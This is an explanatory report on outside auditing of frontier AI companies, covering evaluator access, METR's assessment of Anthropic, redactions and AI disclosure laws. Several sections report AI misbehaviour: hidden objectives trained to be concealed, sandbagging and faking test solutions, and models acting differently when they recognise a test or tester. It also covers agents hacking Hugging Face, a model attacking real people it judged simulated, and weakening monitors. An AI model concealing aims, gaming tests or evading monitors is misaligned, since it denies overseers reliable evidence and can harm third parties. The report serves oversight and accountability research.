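*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and points out that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also argues that black-box results faithfully show how a system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the system responds to auditors as it does to other users.

The most serious risk of giving evaluators access to a model's weights is that someone steals or leaks them. Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators can study the weights without taking a copy. A company could let them run their analyses on its servers through a special API, or build tests on a mock model and submit them to be run on the real one. It could also have them work in a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 experts inspect nuclear facilities on site. Confidentiality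 and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, could reduce the remaining risk. Employees may pose a greater risk than evaluators, because rivals regularly try to hire them. But Casper and colleagues concede that no one has yet worked out how to make an API both flexible and secure, since some readings of a model's internals could let an outsider reconstruct its weights.

Paying for such audits may be harder than securing them. Chiodo says an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and few people have those skills.

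### A model with a hidden aim

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether evaluators could find an aim that a model had learned to conceal. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, chose an aim that ordinary training might produce. During reinforcement learning, a system called a reward model often scores the answers. They taught their model to please reward models even when the scores were wrong, in three steps:

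1. They trained it on invented documents about research showing that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of these preferences in its answers.
3. They trained it not to reveal the aim when questioned.

The model also exploited the five preferences it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

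Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had the weights and the training data all found the aim. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searched the data and tried prompts that might reveal it. The fourth team had only an API and failed. It could not search the invented documents or read the model's activations, so it had to infer the aim from odd answers, such as chocolate in a recipe, which looks like a harmless quirk.

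The result supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team worked without the weights and data, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data was also an unusually good clue because the invented documents described exactly the flaws the model was exploiting, and a real developer's data might contain nothing so direct.

### Later audit experiments

People who know the answer to an auditing game cannot play it again, so later researchers used AI agents instead. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that agents also uncovered a hidden goal, and that the company was using them to help audit models such as Claude 4.

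Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating other users normally. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, and made one model for each combination, 56 in all. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses at the planted behaviour.

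With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% by using another model to write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on those trained most thoroughly not to confess.

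These results weaken the case for demanding weights first. Evaluators would still need more than a public chat window to use the best black-box tools, which require controls such as the ability to write the start of the model's reply. The agent also failed to use good evidence. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed that the model was faking solutions to pass tests. A stronger agent or a human expert might have done better.

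In December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on a game that evaluated ten ways to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify the models that were sandbagging.

Researchers plant an aim in a model so that they know the right answer and can measure how often a method finds it. A method that misses planted aims is unlikely to be reliable on real ones. But success with planted aims may not carry over to real ones. Planting an aim through brief, targeted retraining changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, while an aim that emerged during ordinary training could be spread more widely. Auditors of a real model also don't know whether there is anything to find or when to stop looking.

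An audit that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. If 10% of models have a hidden aim, and an audit detects 58% of those aims and never raises a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. At a detection rate of 22%, the average across tools for the hardest group in *AuditBench*, the chance falls only to about 8%.

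### When models recognise a test

Test results can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to an evaluator, "I think you're testing me", and similar remarks appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, according to Fortune (2025). In 96% of episodes in one of UK AISI's 2026 tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

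The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, not how often it changed its behaviour. Anthropic looked for such changes using internal readouts, which connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

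Other experiments have measured the effect, and their results conflict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The author calls the work very tentative, but it suggests that Fable 5.2 would look more honest than it is in a safety test that it recognised as a test.

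*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, found a gap in the other direction. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it an incorrect one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. For instance, a model might continue despite a warning in a test because it thinks the warning is there to test its persistence, but stop at a similar warning in real use.

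The two findings are compatible because the line in the Fable experiment told the model what the benchmark measured. If both hold, evaluators cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that every model behaves better when watched. They would have to compare tests with records of real use, which only the developer has.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. During UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as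 important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

Evaluators once got some warning from the reasoning trace, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out its working. UK AISI estimates that these problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for those the best earlier model it tested could solve this way. 凤凰网科技 adds that UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour requires long reasoning.

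### When models recognise the tester

The name on an account can also affect the answers. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The study gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. Its set-up imitated Claude Code, which can include the user's email address in the text the model reads.

On average, the differences were small. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident in predictions of its own behaviour when the user was a well-known AI researcher rather than an ordinary member of the public. The differences were much larger for some individuals. On borderline requests, Claude was suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character at Anthropic, 7.3 percentage points less often than of ordinary users. It was suspicious of the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more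 often. An auditor with a recognisable name could therefore misjudge how Claude treats everyone else.

In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence in their own behaviour to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The newest GPT and Claude models' answers still varied with the user's identity, but they mentioned it in fewer than 3% of their reasoning traces, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the tasks involved predictions or grading, so the study is weaker evidence of how models would act on a long piece of work.

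More realistic tests would help with both problems. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave an auditing agent real system prompts, tools and code to build its test scenarios from. In scenarios that tempted the tested model to cheat, a judge model mistook 32.8% of the agent's transcripts for real use, up from 4.6%. When a scenario was dramatic or implausible enough, the task itself still revealed that it was a test. Outsiders would need material from inside the company to build such tests.

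Chiodo would rather sample a model's behaviour when it does not appear to expect scrutiny. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling real conversations doesn't let researchers anticipate new problems.

### Legal risks for independent researchers

Researchers who want to see the answers ordinary users get have to test from ordinary accounts, which can breach the AI company's terms of service. These terms commonly ban attempts to get around safeguards, reverse-engineer a model or collect its outputs automatically. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will help make a weapon may send the same prompts as a criminal. The company can close her account and end the study. On OpenAI's service, a flag on her account could also lead to more refusals and distort her results.

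Some researchers also fear being sued or prosecuted under laws against hacking. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a test for racial bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report faults, give researchers permission in advance, but the company chooses what they may test. OpenAI's 2023 programme excluded prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could defeat GPT-5's biological safeguards on ten questions, but it selected the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

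Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed broader protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for work done in good faith and under rules for reporting faults. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet applicants to keep out criminals posing as researchers, so that a company could not exclude its critics. The promise would be voluntary, however, and researchers would still have only the access that the company sells to everyone.

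## Who gets inside the companies and what they may publish

Outsiders who want more access than an ordinary user account gives usually need an agreement with the company. Government institutes and small research groups have made most of these agreements. The company decides which research groups to admit, what to show them and often what they may publish.

### Government institutes and research groups

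The British government set up UK AISI in 2023 and funds it. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that October. Government testers don't need the companies' money and can use secret information about weapons that a charity would not have, but under a voluntary agreement they still need a company's consent to test its models.

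The best-known research group is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, funded by donations. METR says it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that these companies have also given it access to models and free tokens. It works with UK AISI and advises the EU's AI Office. Apollo Research focuses on whether models deceive their developers. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published this advice in the system card and released a later version, though it was not obliged to do either.

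Evaluators often get access only shortly before a launch. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead spent one month assessing the risk from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whether or not a launch was near. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

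METR looked much further inside one company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because if each model helps to build the next, a company's models could improve faster than its safeguards.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

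In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that METR's access exceeded its expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get the chance. It did learn when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

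| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would make nearly two years of earlier progress in one year. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of question difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure with other developers' models: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities,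 or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added about 80% of the old pace and everything else about 20%. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but one researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

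### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the report describes the missing items in general terms, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a company gets from the same computing power) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

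Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are but cannot fill them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important findings in METR's report. A chip designer or an economist might have spotted an obstacle that METR missed, but they cannot look for one in evidence that Anthropic removed. Outside experts would have been especially useful here, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

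Anthropic explained the redactions by saying that the information could help other AI developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any report at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full version, which would let legislators see the evidence without necessarily giving it to Anthropic's rivals.

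Anthropic also limited the assessment without redacting anything. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A promise never to suppress a finding would therefore not have helped.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

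METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field of research.

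METR published both its original review and an updated one that took account of corrections Anthropic planned to make after the first. Readers could compare the two to see what those corrections were.

The August report showed why an evaluator needs to see more than the public does. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than 2. METR also received a private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been true, but it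 sounded much more certain than the private version.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models.

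### The Hugging Face investigation

In August 2026, METR published a report on how OpenAI agents behaved, reasoned and worked together when they hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can.

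She has an interest in defending her employer's work, and nobody can repeat the analysis exactly without the prompts. Still, no reader of the November assessment could interpret it as well as METR could. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because a rival learns little of commercial value from an account of how some agents broke into a website but might learn a lot from figures on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models.

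A short investigation also leaves no outsider to check whether the company fixes the problems found. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, as it stood on 21 July. They found several. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

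### The offers to admit embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. He proposed that each leading company give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees', and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

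Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said he would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", but he kept the right to redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Krywko notes that Amodei explicitly ruled out redacting a finding just because it was unfavourable.

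The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, replied on 18 September with a letter signed by dozens of people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists its main conditions:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own risk assessors have
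- direct access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different views and specialities

Access to the board would let evaluators bypass the managers they were criticising. Using several evaluators would make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly group. METR belongs to the coalition, so it helped set conditions from which it stood to benefit.

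Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive this kind of access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six of them got company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, but Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings. METR did most of the work for its November assessment before this arrangement began, so the assessment is a poor test of what embedded evaluators can do.

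Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it for money or operations. That excludes an evaluator that could not survive without Anthropic but allows one with weaker business ties, such as Accenture, which has had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to its business clients.

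### The dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI asked for more control in private than their public statements suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that they had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

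These precautions could make the evaluations worse. An engineer may be less candid about a safety problem when a colleague is listening. A small group like METR has few specialists and would have more trouble comparing companies if each specialist could work at only one company at a time.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, though. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. It already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, according to its account of its precautions (METR, 2026). At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased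 model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

Better security would prevent theft but would not settle what evaluators may publish. A person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that the information they most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The November assessment, which came out three weeks later, had this problem because a figure for algorithmic progress shows how quickly Anthropic's models might become dangerous and also shows competitors how far ahead Anthropic is.

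Redaction can be defended on safety grounds as well as commercial ones. If AI is already advancing too fast, publishing a technique that speeds up research could make matters worse. This justifies hiding the technique, but it is a weaker reason to hide a total that shows how much all the techniques have achieved together. Publishing the total could still help a rival, for example by showing whether a line of research is worth pursuing. Anthropic could reduce that risk by releasing figures after a delay, or by letting an outside referee read each redacted passage and decide whether it contains a trade secret. At present, the company that benefits from secrecy makes that decision. Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, who expects such decisions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

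### Access and independence

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says auditors primarily need access to people. But he also told Krywko that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks may come to see its staff as friends and then find it hard to criticise them. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both of Chiodo's points are sound, but they are hard to reconcile, because an evaluator who keeps a distance from the engineers will also learn less from them.

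In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

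METR's record doesn't suggest that Anthropic controls its conclusions. METR criticised the evidence in the February report, challenged the wording of the August one and publicly objected to the November redactions. But outsiders can't see whether METR softened or left out any criticisms. METR has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. This objection would hold even if METR's staff had no personal ties to Anthropic. Government supervisors can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot remove them. Anthropic can end METR's access. METR could then publish a complaint, which would embarrass Anthropic, particularly after Amodei's promises, but would not restore METR's access or oblige the company to fix anything.

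### Evidence before verification

Cotra doubts that evaluators should concentrate on verifying what companies say. She argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model can do well on a safety benchmark because it learned during training to pass the benchmark. The companies' claims about this risk are mostly too general to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An evaluator who verified every claim might therefore still learn little about the danger.

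She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists. They would choose a question relevant to the risk, form hypotheses, look for evidence in whatever ways they could devise, and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less from fast progress, could join the debate. The public could also tell careful evaluators from lenient ones, which nobody can do when evaluators publish only a verdict.

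The November assessment fits the first half of this programme well, because METR asked its own question and produced new evidence, but the redactions undid much of the second half. Cotra accepts that companies will redact some material, but she also hopes that competitors will learn from each other's evidence, and Anthropic gave that possibility as its reason for redacting. The conflict is less severe for evidence about safeguards, because a company could explain how it monitors its agents without explaining how it trains them, although attackers might also find the details useful.

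Some claims are specific enough to verify now. An evaluator can check whether a company tested a model before its staff began using it, how much computing power it devotes to safety, and whether its public report agrees with its private one. METR compared the public and private versions in its review of the August report, but Anthropic stopped it from checking how much computing power went to safety. Cotra also considers verification valuable, and her objection applies mainly to broad claims that a company is successfully managing the risk of losing control of its models.

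### A standards body for the industry

Evaluators have no agreed standard for rigorous examinations of AI companies. Some experts told Reuters that without a standard or legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them. One proposed remedy is an industry-wide standards body that could set minimum terms of access, decide who is qualified to evaluate, and rule on disputed redactions. If it also collected fees from all the companies and assigned the evaluators, no company could pick its own evaluator or punish a critical one by hiring another.

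If the largest AI companies funded the body and appointed its board, they could agree on rules that suited all of them, and an evaluator that offended one company might lose work at the rest. The body could also act too early. Cotra thinks shared technical standards will probably be necessary, but that the field does not yet know enough about the current risk, or about which safeguards work, to discuss them properly. A standard written now might let companies earn a certificate by passing tests that a model can recognise and game.

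American accountants set and policed many of their own auditing standards until the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can fine them or bar them from doing those audits. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees, so a company that dislikes an auditor's findings cannot withhold its share.

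## What the law requires developers to disclose

Several governments now require AI companies to disclose information they could once keep private. The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already apply. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a law that requires annual audits. The US federal government has no comparable law and relies on voluntary agreements and its power over exports.

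The table compares what the EU, California and New York require of the largest developers.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies as in California |
| What the public gets | A summary of training content | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Information about safety protocols |
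| What officials get | Technical documentation on request, risk assessments, incident reports | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Who can check | The European Commission, which can test the model | The state's attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
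| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The thresholds depend on training compute, which most companies do not publish. A rough outside estimate puts GPT-6 Astra's training compute between about 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The EU's heavier duties therefore almost certainly apply to it, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether California's SB 53 does. OpenAI has removed that doubt by publishing a safety framework under SB 53. If a company said nothing about a model near the threshold, a violation would be harder to detect.

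### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation covering its architecture, number of parameters, training data, computing power and energy use. But the company must hand this over only if a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withheld most of the same information from the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

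Businesses that build on a model get a shorter description of its abilities and limits. The public gets only the summary of training content, which revealed little in Astra's case. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, developers of open-source models must also publish this summary, but they do not have to keep the technical documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

"Systemic risk" means, roughly, the potential to do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

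The Act does not explain in detail how to meet these requirements, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code went far beyond the Act. The Act still applies to companies that did not sign, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

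Companies that signed the safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. In most cases they also have to bring in independent evaluators, but a developer that cannot find qualified ones may go without. This exception could make much of the requirement ineffective as long as nobody has settled who is qualified. The European Commission has held a workshop with experts to work out what independence and expertise evaluators need.

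The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. According to Agence Europe, the AI Office's director told members of the European Parliament that the Commission gained the right on that date to demand information, get access to models for evaluation and impose fines. It can ask for access through an API or for deeper access that includes source code, and it can appoint outside experts to test the models. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The voluntary arrangements with METR and the British government's institute include no such powers.

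According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a panel of independent scientists can also prompt the Commission to act if a simple majority of the panel votes to alert it to a risky model.

### The EU's inquiries and the research exemption

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, announced in October 2026 that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office's first requests for information went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. That summer, OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, and a Claude model under test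 had broken into three outside organisations.

Both companies had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. A company that ignores or misleads the Commission risks a fine.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could turn its inquiries into formal investigations that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

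The AI Act may not support the Commission's position, because it does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, and both incidents happened during testing. Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of models already on the market. He calls the attack the most consequential AI security incident so far, but concludes that OpenAI had no clear channel for reporting it to the AI Office.

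There are also arguments for applying the Act to internal models. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources likewise said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A company also arguably puts a model into service when its staff start using it for everyday work, even if no customer can buy it. That argument would bring many internal models under the Act, but it is weaker for a model that was still undergoing a cybersecurity test.

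If the exemption holds, European law will not cover much of what regulators most want to know, because companies usually run their most dangerous tests before release. Küsters points out that independent air accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. He recommends that the Commission clarify how companies should report incidents during pre-release tests, either in the Code of Practice or in separate guidance.

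### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Brookings, the framework must also cover other topics, including how they protect unreleased weights and would respond to an incident. Developers must review the framework every year and publish a report on each new model no later than its release. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

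The developer must also follow its own framework. California requires developers to say "whether and how" they manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It prescribes no particular standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Some information goes only to the state. Developers report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could provide information about unreleased models, which the public hears little about. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses.

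The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU could fine the same company €15 million.

### The first year of SB 53

The law's incident reporting requirement can leave out large attacks. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

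The definition of a critical safety incident explains this. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but few incidents reach the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it. Snow's answer implies that the attack did not fit this category either. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom it gave access.

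In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

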